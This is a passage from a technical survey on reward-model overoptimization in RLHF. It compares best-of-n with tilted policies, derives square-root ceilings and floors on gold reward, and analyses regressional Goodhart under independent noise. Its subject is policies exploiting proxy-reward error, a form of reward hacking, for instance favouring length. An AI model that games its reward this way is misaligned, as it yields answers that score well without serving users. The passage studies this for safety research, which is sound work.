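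$$\alpha_{\text{true}} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{0.8}} \approx 1.12, \qquad \beta_{\text{true}} = \frac{\beta}{0.8} \approx 0.31.$$

The overstatement stretches the curve horizontally and makes β too small, but it doesn't change the height of the peak or the value of n at the peak.

The distortion is worse if the overstatement grows with n, as it does when more prompts reach their ceilings. The right side of the curve then stretches more than the left, so the decline looks gentler than it is. A curve that is quadratic in the formula's d would not be quadratic in the true d.

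Beirami and colleagues conclude that published best-of-n results are conservative, because the method achieved its rewards with less KL divergence than reported. This is true for win rates and proxy rewards, which rise with n, but not for gold reward beyond the turning point. Gold reward is falling there, so shifting the curve left to correct the KL divergence makes the gold reward at a given KL divergence lower than reported.

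Gao and colleagues used the uncorrected formula. Their prompts covered a broad range of instructions and probably included some with few plausible answers, so their best-of-n values of β may be somewhat too low.

### Best-of-n compared with the tilted policy

Many derivations use the tilted policy because it gives the highest average proxy reward for its KL divergence. Applying them to best-of-n data requires knowing how similar the best-of-n policy is to the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that comparing their KL divergences from the reference policy isn't enough, because two policies can have the same KL divergence from the reference policy and still differ from each other.

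Best-of-n multiplies a response's reference probability by a constant times F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, where F is the distribution function of the proxy reward r. The tilted policy multiplies it by a constant times exp(λr). The two agree for every response only if log F(r) is linear in r. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove this for continuous rewards in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. Under this condition, the reward has a maximum, and the shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. For a vocabulary of V equally likely one-word responses with rewards of this form, they find that the KL divergence between the two policies shrinks like 1/V².

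For other reward distributions, the match is approximate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, measured success by win rate, the probability that the new policy's response outscores a draw from the reference policy. The win rate is the average rank u, so the policy that maximizes it is the reference policy tilted by rank instead of raw score. Best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), less than one percentage point below the optimum at every n.

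The table also includes a case where the raw scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. In this case, the tilted policy exactly reaches Mroueh's upper bound of √2·d.

| n | Win rate, best-of-n | Highest possible at the same KL | Proxy gain, best-of-n | Highest possible at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 91.0% | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.51 | 2.69 |
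| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

With normal scores, best-of-n still gets close to the possible gain, between 91% and 94% of it, but its responses are distributed differently from a tilted policy's. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by a tilted policy with λ close to √(2 log n) divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A tilted policy matched this way can have the right average score but the wrong spread. For example, if a tilted policy has the same average score as best-of-1,000, which is 3.24, about 16% of its responses score above 4.24, compared with about 1% for best-of-1,000. If the proxy is least reliable at extreme scores, the tilted policy will produce more responses that the proxy scores wrongly.

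Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved a more general result for long responses, assuming that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. If n grows exponentially with response length, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy goes to zero as responses get longer, though the total divergence may not. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response requires an n of about 22,000. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to models in which each token depends on a limited number of previous ones, with a reward that is a sum of local terms. A neural reward model that scores the whole answer does not have this form.

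Yang and colleagues also compared the policies numerically, using the log probabilities of a second random distribution as rewards. With more than 1,000 possible responses, the KL divergence between the policies stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 responses, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The 0.01 figure may come from a favorable case, because drawing the second distribution by normalizing uniform random numbers, a common method, gives almost exactly the reward distribution for which the policies coincide.

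Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and bounded rewards, but it is too loose to be useful. For a reward between −M and M, λ must be at least Δ/(2M) to produce a KL divergence of Δ nats. Substituting this into the bound gives at least 5.9 nats at Δ = 2, and more as Δ grows.

A variant of best-of-n comes closest to the tilted policy. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) draw the number of responses at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, this Best-of-Poisson policy needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the tilted policy to reach the same average proxy reward. Ordinary best-of-2 needs about 0.02 nats more and best-of-10 about 0.005. Khalaf and colleagues describe their method as an approximation to RLHF, but making the rewards uniform replaces scores with ranks, whereas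 RLHF usually optimizes scores. The comparison is also with the exact optimum of RLHF, which a training run may not reach.

None of these results directly concern gold reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) notes that best-of-n still depends critically on the quality of the proxy. However, if two policies give nearly the same probability to every response, their gold rewards must be nearly the same too. A derivation for the policy tilted by rank should therefore describe best-of-n well, while one for the policy tilted by raw score needs more care with extreme responses.

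### The KL divergence of trained policies

PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect. In the runs that Gao and colleagues made without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root d grew in proportion to the steps. If KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, steady movement in one direction would produce this quadratic growth, whereas a random walk would produce only linear growth. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, PPO policies went beyond 200 nats, which best-of-n could reach only with about 10⁸⁷ responses per prompt.

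An identity shows what the extra KL divergence means. Let π be any policy, and let π_λ be the tilted policy with the same average proxy reward. The algebra in Yang and colleagues' proof then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

If PPO reaches a proxy reward at a KL divergence of 40 nats from the reference policy, and the tilted policy reaches the same reward at 6, the PPO policy is 34 nats from the tilted policy. Word choices that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward can account for a difference this large. Suppose a typical response contains 50 places where the reference policy picks one of two synonyms with equal probability. A policy that always picks the first one adds 50 × log 2 ≈ 35 nats, and it can do so without changing either reward.

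If all the extra KL divergence were of this harmless kind, a KL penalty should remove some of it and improve both rewards at a given KL divergence, at least before the turning point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the additional proxy reward was almost entirely reward error. This suggests that the difference between PPO and the tilted policy affects reward error as well as style. The evidence is limited because gold reward changes little near its peak and the result may depend on the training settings.

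A theory of the tilted policy therefore gives the smallest KL divergence at which any policy can reach a given average proxy reward. It doesn't predict the KL divergence at which a PPO run will reach that reward. It also doesn't determine the run's gold reward, since two policies with the same average proxy reward can favor different responses. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward avoids the first problem but not the second.

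The KL values of trained policies are also less certain. The direct estimate averages the log ratio over sampled responses, and Coste and colleagues avoided it because it is noisy and can be negative. Gui and colleagues add that an optimizer penalized by an estimate can exploit its errors. In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, some training methods nearly doubled the average response length, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect such large changes.

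The KL divergence doesn't always increase during training. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which studied response length in RLHF, PPO runs with a KL penalty usually moved back toward the reference policy in the second half of training. Some training curves in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also turn back along the KL axis. Such a run passes through the same d twice, and if the gold reward differs between those two points, no formula in d alone can fit the run.

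### Possible origins of the logarithmic formula

Nobody has derived the d log d formula from the way PPO works, and the explanations below are conjectures.

One possibility is that PPO follows the best-of-n curve on a distorted axis. A constant distortion isn't enough: if PPO always used ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n for the same effect, its curve would still be quadratic in d. But suppose PPO's KL divergence grew as the 1.44th power of the KL divergence that best-of-n needs for the same gold reward. The quadratic formula would then become

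$$R(d) = a\,d^{0.69} - b\,d^{1.39}.$$

When their peaks are in the same place, this curve differs from the logarithmic curve by at most 4% of the peak height between the origin and the zero crossing. It also has an infinite slope at the origin. An experimenter could easily mistake one curve for the other.

Two observations count against this explanation. Stretching the axis can't change the height of the peak, yet Gao and colleagues found a higher peak for PPO than for best-of-n. They also report that the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d for both methods, which suggests a constant distortion at high KL divergence. A direct test would match PPO checkpoints with best-of-n policies of equal proxy reward and plot their KL divergences against each other.

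The shape could also come from how training spreads KL divergence across prompts. Best-of-n has the same KL divergence on every prompt if responses don't repeat, so averaging quadratic per-prompt curves gives another quadratic. A trained policy can change its answers to some prompts much more than to others. The average is still quadratic if each prompt's d stays in fixed proportion to the overall d, but it may not be if those proportions shift during training. Checking this would require KL estimates for individual prompts.

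The formula could also reflect something specific to PPO. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues don't know why this limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the logarithmic formula to methods that don't use PPO, but a quadratic in d fitted their data about equally well, so the logarithmic fit is not good evidence against a PPO-specific cause.

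## Deriving the rise and the limits on any gold-reward curve

Reward curves start out nearly straight when plotted against d. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported this for PPO runs on a chat assistant, where the reward model's score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The paper explains this with a series expansion around the starting policy. For small changes to the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, because its minimum, zero, is at the starting policy. Expected reward grows linearly with the change, because the starting policy has not yet been optimized for this reward. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

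Carrying out the expansion also gives the slope. Write the new policy as π = π_ref·(1 + εh), where ε is small and h is a function of the response that averages zero under the reference policy. The expected reward changes by ε·Cov(r, h) and the KL divergence is about ε²·Var(h)/2, so

$$\frac{\text{gain in reward}}{d} \approx \sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{sd}(r)\;\mathrm{corr}(r,h),$$

with the standard deviation and the correlation taken under the reference policy. For the tilted policy, h is the reward itself minus its mean, so the correlation is 1 and the slope is as steep as possible. Changes that don't affect the reward lower the correlation. An optimizer that needs ten times the KL divergence for the same small gain has a correlation of 1/√10, or about 0.32.

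The same calculation works for gold reward when the optimizer only sees the proxy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves an exact version. If g is the gold reward, r the proxy reward and λ the strength of the tilt, then g changes by

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(g,\ \frac{e^{\lambda r}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}}\right),$$

which is about λ·Cov(g, r) for small λ. The gold curve therefore starts with a slope of √2·sd(g)·ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.7 gives a slope of about 1. For best-of-n with normally distributed scores, the factor √2 ≈ 1.41 drops to about 1.28. So the early rise needs only a proxy that is somewhat better than chance at ranking ordinary answers, and α in the quadratic formula is roughly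 a measure of how much better.

The chat-assistant paper also suggested that most of RLHF training stays in the region where the expansion is accurate. The straight line is weak evidence for this, because some rewards give a straight line at any distance. The KL divergence in those runs, though typically below 100 nats, also allows changes far too large for the expansion to describe whole responses. The paper made a bolder guess that the line might be an upper bound on reward, which turned out to be right under a condition on the tails.

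### The square-root ceiling

The proof rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which limits how much any average can change when one probability distribution replaces another. For every function h of the response,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi h \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{h}.$$

An appendix to *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) has a short proof. Move the KL divergence to the left and combine the two averages under π:

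$$\mathbb{E}_\pi h - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \log\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}\,e^{h}\right) \le \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}\,e^{h}\right) \le \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{h}.$$

The first inequality is Jensen's (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average). In the last step, π cancels. The two sides are equal when the quantity inside the logarithm is the same for every response, which means π is the reference policy tilted by h.

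Mroueh applies the inequality to h = λ(r − E_ref r) for a positive number λ. If the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference policy, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2, so

$$\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi r - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}} r) \le \mathrm{KL} + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi r - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}} r \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

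This holds for every positive λ, so the best bound comes from the λ that makes the right side smallest. Its derivative, −KL/λ² + σ²/2, is zero at λ = √(2·KL)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(KL/2), and their sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi r - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}} r \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} = \sigma\sqrt{2}\;d.$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the optimizer found π, so a better algorithm can't exceed this ceiling. Mroueh averages over prompts before choosing λ, so the result holds for the average KL divergence reported in experiments.

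When the reward is normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches the ceiling exactly. Multiplying a normal density with mean μ and variance σ² by exp(λr) and renormalizing gives a normal density with mean μ + λσ² and the same variance. The gain is λσ² and the KL divergence is λ²σ²/2, so the gain equals σ√(2·KL). The reward is therefore exactly linear in d, however far the policy moves.

For other rewards, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* replaces the bound with an exact expression. Under the tilted policy, log(π_λ/π_ref) equals λr minus a constant. Averaging this under π_λ and then under π_ref, and subtracting, removes the constant:

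$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda} r - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}} r = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

The sum of the two KL divergences is the Jeffreys divergence. For a normal reward both are λ²σ²/2, which gives λσ² again.

Best-of-n with standard normal scores stays slightly below the ceiling. At n = 1,000, its average score is 3.24 and the ceiling is 3.44. At n = 60,000, its average score is about 4.27 and the ceiling is 4.47. The textbook bound on the expected maximum of n normals, √(2 log n), is looser (3.72 at n = 1,000) because it uses log n instead of the smaller KL divergence in the same minimization over λ.

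Using the exact expression, the same paper estimated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence for a 1-billion-parameter summarization model and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for safety. The estimates needed only responses from the starting models, 10,000 per prompt. At every KL divergence tested, best-of-n was on or near the estimated limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning method) were well below it, even after a search over training settings. However, the estimate works by reweighting the sampled responses, so it can't cover KL divergences above log(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats, which many PPO runs far exceed.

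### How the ceiling depends on the tails

The square root comes from the sub-Gaussian assumption, and heavier tails change it. Mroueh also treats sub-gamma rewards, whose upper tails can be as heavy as an exponential. The condition is

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}r)} \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2(1-c\lambda)} \qquad \text{for } 0<\lambda<1/c,$$

where c sets the scale of the exponential part. The steps are the same as before. Putting λ = √(2·KL)/(σ + c√(2·KL)) into the bound gives

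$$\mathbb{E}_\pi r - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}} r \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} + c\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The new term is linear in the KL divergence, so it is quadratic in d and eventually dominates. An exponential reward with mean 1 satisfies the condition with σ = c = 1. Tilting it to raise its mean by 10 takes 7.6 nats, and the sub-gamma ceiling on the rise at that divergence is 11.5. A normal reward with the same standard deviation could rise by only 3.9 at the same divergence.

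Mroueh suggests aiming for a reference policy whose rewards have heavier tails, since this raises the ceiling. This is good advice for gold reward, where a heavier tail means the policy sometimes writes exceptionally good answers. But a heavier tail in the proxy reward can also come from the reward error, in which case a higher ceiling on the proxy does not imply better answers.

On the scale that Zhang and colleagues use, where θ = 2 is sub-Gaussian and θ = 1 exponential, the expected maximum of n rewards grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). For large n, the best-of-n value of d is close to √(log n), so this is growth like d^(2/θ), which is linear in d for θ = 2, quadratic for θ = 1 and quartic for θ = 1/2. Below θ = 1, the average of exp(λr) can be infinite for every positive λ. The right side of the Donsker–Varadhan bound is then infinite, and the argument gives no ceiling at all. Zhang and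 colleagues recover a finite one by measuring the change in policy with a Rényi divergence,

$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{a},$$

of order a above 1. It approaches the KL divergence as a approaches 1, and larger orders penalize large probability ratios more.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 reward-model scores for each of two partial solutions to a mathematics contest problem. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely matched a truncated normal distribution. This favors the square-root law, but the evidence comes from one problem and one reward model, and 5,000 samples show the tail only as far as best-of-n reaches at about 7.5 nats.

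The best-of-n proxy curve that Gao and colleagues measured is a second, indirect check. It bends slightly downward when plotted against d. Normally distributed scores would make it bend slightly upward, with a slope of 1.31 between n = 2 and n = 10 and 1.39 between n = 100 and n = 1,000. Either the proxy scores had a lighter upper tail than a normal distribution has, or repeated responses made the formula overstate the KL divergence at large n. Neither explanation suggests a heavy-tailed proxy reward in the range they measured.

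Mroueh also derives bounds that use the tails of the reward under the optimized policy. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under both policies, with parameters σ_π and σ_ref, then for every order a between 0 and 1

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi r - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}} r \le \sqrt{2\,\big((1-a)\,\sigma_\pi^2 + a\,\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2\big)\,\frac{D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{a}}.$$

As *a* approaches 1, this bound becomes the original ceiling. As *a* approaches 0, it becomes σ_π√(2·KL(π_ref‖π)), the result of swapping the two policies in the proof. The new bounds are tighter when optimization greatly narrows the spread of rewards without raising the divergence too much.

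Best-of-n narrows the spread, but it doesn't meet the second condition. For the best of 1,000 normal scores, the variance falls from 1 to about 0.12, while the KL divergence in the swapped direction is 992 nats. The swapped bound is therefore above 15 and the bound for a = 1/2 is at least 3.5, both looser than the original square-root ceiling of 3.44. These bounds concern a single reward and don't cover a second one that falls while the first rises. Mroueh's comparison to Goodhart's law is therefore too generous, since it rests only on the fact that the bounds, when they are tighter, can put the square-root ceiling out of reach.

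### A ceiling and a floor for gold reward

The Donsker–Varadhan argument doesn't require the optimizer to be maximizing r, so it applies to gold reward too, even when the policy was trained on something else. Aouad and colleagues use it this way in a model with normally distributed gold rewards, alongside a second limit set by the amount of preference data. Aminian and colleagues likewise note that the gain in true reward is at most of order √KL.

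The sub-Gaussian condition also covers negative λ, so the proof works for −g as well as for g. The result is a floor as well as a ceiling:

$$-\sigma\sqrt{2}\;d \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi g - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,g \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2}\;d.$$

A policy at KL divergence d² can't have lost more gold reward than this, however badly the proxy misled it.

Both fitted formulas break these limits somewhere. For the quadratic formula, d(α − βd) stays under the ceiling if α is at most σ√2, and it crosses the floor at

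$$d = \frac{\alpha + \sigma\sqrt{2}}{\beta}.$$

The logarithmic formula, d(α − β log d), also breaks the limits: it is above the ceiling when d is less than exp((α − σ√2)/β) and below the floor when d is greater than exp((α + σ√2)/β). The table gives the crossing points at σ = 1 for the running example of each formula and for the logarithmic curve with the same peak as the quadratic one.

| Formula | Above the ceiling when | Below the floor when |
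|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, α = 1, β = 0.25 | never | d > 9.7 (93 nats) |
| Logarithmic, α = 1, β = 0.25 | d < 0.19 (0.04 nats) | d > 15,600 (240 million nats) |
| Logarithmic, α ≈ 0.85, β = 0.5 | d < 0.32 (0.1 nats) | d > 92 (about 8,500 nats) |

Setting σ = 1 is reasonable for the original experiment because Gao and colleagues scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. If that variance includes differences between prompts, the spread within a prompt is smaller on average. However, a skewed distribution can have a sub-Gaussian parameter larger than its standard deviation, which would move the limits outward.

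The violation near zero is small. A PPO run covers the first 0.1 nats almost immediately, and the gold reward there is close to zero anyway. The violation matters more for the predicted benefit of repeated training, which is βd log k for k rounds that together cover a distance d. If the distances add up, the final policy is at distance d from the original one, so its gain can't exceed σ√2·d. In the running example, the predicted total gain exceeds this limit once k is above about 5.2d, or 52 rounds at d = 10. Gao and colleagues expected a maximum number of rounds, and this limit implies one.

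At large d, both formulas fail because they fall faster than any straight line, while the floor is a straight line. The quadratic formula crosses the floor at 93 nats, far beyond any possible best-of-n experiment, since reaching that distance would take about 10⁴¹ responses per prompt. The formula predicts a gold reward there of −13.7, almost 14 standard deviations below the starting average. So sub-Gaussian gold reward is consistent with the measurements, but not with the fitted formula holding at every distance.

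Gao and colleagues say in one place that the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization. For gold reward to keep falling quadratically without end, its lower tail must be heavier than that of a normal distribution. Applying the sub-gamma bound to −g allows a loss of up to σ√2·d + c·d², so a quadratic fall can continue indefinitely if c is at least β. The probability that a response is worse than average by more than x would then have to shrink roughly like exp(−x/β). With β = 0.25, this tail becomes heavier than a normal one only beyond about 8 standard deviations below the mean, so ordinary samples of gold rewards can't show whether it exists.

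For an actual language model, gold reward cannot fall without limit, because one of the model's finitely many responses has the lowest gold reward. Both formulas must therefore fail at some distance for every such model. The tail assumption affects only the distance at which they fail, since a reward confined to a range of width w is always sub-Gaussian with σ = w/2 (Hoeffding's lemma).

### What the ceiling leaves open

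The limits constrain the curve's shape only weakly, as three choices of proxy show. Suppose the gold reward is normal with σ = 1 under the reference policy, and the optimizer produces the tilted policy. The gold curve follows the ceiling if the proxy equals the gold reward, stays at zero if the proxy is independent of it, and follows the floor if the proxy is its negative. The gold reward has the same distribution under the reference policy in all three cases, so no assumption about its tails can produce a turning point or a fall without information about the proxy.

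For the tilted policy, a simple identity locates the turning point. Differentiating the average gold reward with respect to the strength of the tilt gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda} g = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g, r),$$

where the covariance is taken under the tilted policy itself. At λ = 0 it is the covariance that determines the initial slope. The gold reward keeps rising as long as higher proxy scores still go with higher gold rewards among the responses that the current policy produces. It peaks when that covariance reaches zero and falls once it is negative. A derivation of the hump therefore has to explain why a proxy that ranks ordinary responses well would rank high-scoring ones backwards, and that depends on how the reward error is distributed among them.

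## Reward error that is independent of quality

The simplest model of reward error treats it as noise, with the error z independent of the gold reward g among the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Selecting for a high proxy reward r = g + z then favors responses with high z as well as those with high g. Similarly, students who get the top marks in one exam tend to do slightly worse in the next, because luck contributed to their first result. Gao and colleagues call the resulting shortfall in gold reward regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

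### The regressional identity

Suppose g and z are both normal with mean zero, and their variances are σ² and τ². Let

$$k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

and consider the quantity g − kr. Its covariance with r is σ² − k(σ² + τ²) = 0. Since g and r are jointly normal, zero covariance means that g − kr is independent of r, so its average is zero at every proxy score. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid r=c] = k\,c.$$

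If the means aren't zero, the same formula relates the gain in gold reward to the gain in proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues also prove a small-noise version, in which g is still normal but z can have any density supported within δ of its mean. They expand the density f of the gold reward around c, which gives an expected gold reward of c + τ²f′(c)/f(c). For a normal density this is c(1 − τ²/σ²), which differs from kc by much less than τ² as δ shrinks. The approximation holds at a fixed score, so it doesn't cover extreme scores under noise of a given size. But the noise can't do much harm there either, because the gold reward stays within δ of the proxy reward.

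If g and z each have variance 1, tilting by exp(λ(g + z)) moves both means to λ. Each shift adds λ²/2 to the KL divergence, for a total of λ², so d = λ. The gold reward is therefore d and the proxy reward is 2d. Half of the proxy reward's gain is noise, but the gold reward never falls as d increases.

The identity holds for any method that selects on the proxy score alone. In the same example, best-of-1,000 sampling gives an average proxy reward of 4.58 and an average gold reward of 2.29.

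The model also ties k to the proxy's accuracy a, the probability that it orders two random responses to a prompt correctly. By a standard formula for jointly normal variables, a = 1/2 + arcsin(√k)/π, or equivalently

$$k = \cos^2(\pi a).$$

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to equal variances for quality and reward error. About nine tenths of the proxy gain is real at 90% accuracy, but only about a tenth is real at 60%.

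In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) solved this relation numerically and compared it with best-of-n data. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. Some pairs were far from the predicted relation. The gold reward hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it clearly declined for nearly all proxies.

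The outliers are weak evidence because the design conflicts with the model's independence assumption. If A's score is B's score plus independent noise, then B's score is A's score minus that noise, which is part of A's score and so not independent of it. Independence can therefore hold in at most one direction for each pair. The decline is stronger evidence because, for jointly normal scores with a positive correlation, expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy score, whichever model is the gold one.

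### Noise as an interpretation of α and β

Gao and colleagues use the identity to attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to independent noise, and β mostly to failures outside the training distribution. They did not test this interpretation separately.

The gap between the measured slopes doesn't directly measure noise, because it depends on the units of the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's preference probabilities. In the normal model, the best multiplier is close to k when score differences are small. The rescaled proxy then predicts the gold reward without bias, and the two curves coincide no matter how noisy the proxy was. With variances of 1, the best multiplier is about 0.42, so the rescaled proxy would rise by 0.84d, slightly less than the gold reward.

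α is more informative on its own as a rough measure of the correlation between the two rewards, at least for best-of-n. In the normal model this correlation is √k, which falls as the noise grows and doesn't depend on the proxy's units. The correlation can also weaken for other reasons, such as when informative answers tend to be long and the proxy learns to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart and expect it to look much like independent noise in their experiments.

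α also changed with proxy size under best-of-n but not under reinforcement learning. Both optimizers used the same proxies, with the same noise on the reference policy's responses, so at least one of the two α values must reflect something besides noise.

The interpretation of β fits the finding that larger proxies have a smaller β, since larger networks are plausibly more robust. For best-of-n, however, "outside the training distribution" can only mean rare within that distribution, because the reference policy generated both the candidate responses and the responses in the training comparisons. If the proxy fails at high n, it fails on responses for which its training data contained few similar examples.

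Independent noise can also produce a positive β without any failure of this kind. Let the gold reward be standard normal and the noise exponential with mean 1, shifted to average zero if desired. At a high proxy score c, the density of the gold reward is proportional to

$$e^{-g^2/2}\,e^{-(c-g)} \propto e^{-(g-1)^2/2} \qquad (g<c),$$

which is nearly a normal density with mean 1. Gold reward therefore rises toward 1 and levels off, because further increases in the score come from the noise. A quadratic fitted to this curve has a positive β and predicts a fall that never comes. Only a measured fall is evidence of something worse than this kind of noise.

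### When independent noise can cause a turning point

For the tilted policy, independence alone rules out a turning point in gold reward. The weight exp(λr) is the product of exp(λg) and exp(λz), so g and z remain independent after tilting. Gold reward rises with λ when the covariance of g and r is positive. Because g and z are independent, this covariance equals the variance of g, which is positive at every λ for which the tilted policy exists.

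In a related theorem, Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero if the error is independent and light-tailed and the gold reward is light-tailed and unbounded. The exponential example shows that the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition. Exponential noise is light-tailed by their definition, but the average gold reward under the tilted policy is λ, and no optimal policy exists once λ reaches 1. The conclusion holds if both tails are lighter than every exponential.

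Best-of-n weights responses differently, so it needs a separate argument. Here the noise must have a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. Normal, logistic, exponential and uniform densities are log-concave, but heavy-tailed densities are not.

The proof uses the fact that two non-decreasing functions a and b of the same random quantity never have a negative covariance. If x and x′ are independent draws of that quantity, the differences a(x) − a(x′) and b(x) − b(x′) never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either.

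Now let p be the density of the gold reward and f the density of the noise. At proxy score c, the odds of a gold reward of v against a lower one of u are

$$\frac{p(v)}{p(u)}\cdot\frac{f(c-v)}{f(c-u)}.$$

The log of these odds has derivative (log f)′(c − v) − (log f)′(c − u) with respect to c, which is never negative because c − v is less than c − u and the slope of a concave function never increases. A higher score therefore never lowers the odds of the higher gold reward in any such pair. Moving to a higher score multiplies the density of the gold reward by a non-decreasing function h(g) with average 1, so the expected gold reward changes by Cov(g, h(g)), which is never negative. Increasing n never lowers the highest proxy score, so the average gold reward never falls.

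Statisticians call this property of the odds a monotone likelihood ratio. Saumard and Wellner (2014) explain in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity* that shifted copies of a density have this property exactly when the density is log-concave. They also review a more general monotonicity theorem that Bradley Efron proved in 1965. Milgrom (1981) shows in the economics paper *Good News and Bad News* that a higher signal is better news under every prior belief only if the ratio condition holds. So if the noise isn't log-concave, there is some distribution of gold rewards for which a higher proxy score means a lower expected gold reward.

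Such noise need not be heavy-tailed. Suppose gold rewards are standard normal and the proxy is perfect, except that a random 1% of responses, good and bad alike, get 6 extra points. These are the approximate results for best-of-n:

| n | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.09 |
| 250 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.51 |

At n = 25, most samples contain no response with extra points, so best-of-n usually picks the best answer. At n = 250, a typical sample contains two or three such responses, and one of them wins almost regardless of its quality. At n = 1,000, there are about ten, and the best of them wins. With the same rewards, the tilted policy has no turning point, so a derivation that uses it in place of best-of-n can lose the turning point it was meant to explain.

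### Why gold reward cannot fall below its starting level

In the table, gold reward falls by almost half. It never falls below zero, and this lower limit holds for every kind of independent noise, provided the optimizer favors higher proxy scores.

Suppose the new policy multiplies each response's reference probability by w(r), where w is non-decreasing and averages 1. Best-of-n and the tilted policy both have this form. The change in average gold reward is then

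$$\mathbb{E}_\pi g - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,g = \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\;w(g+z)\big).$$

For a fixed error z, both g and w(g + z) are non-decreasing functions of g, so their covariance isn't negative. Because g and z are independent, g has the same average at every value of z. The overall covariance is therefore the average of these fixed-error covariances, so it can't be negative either.

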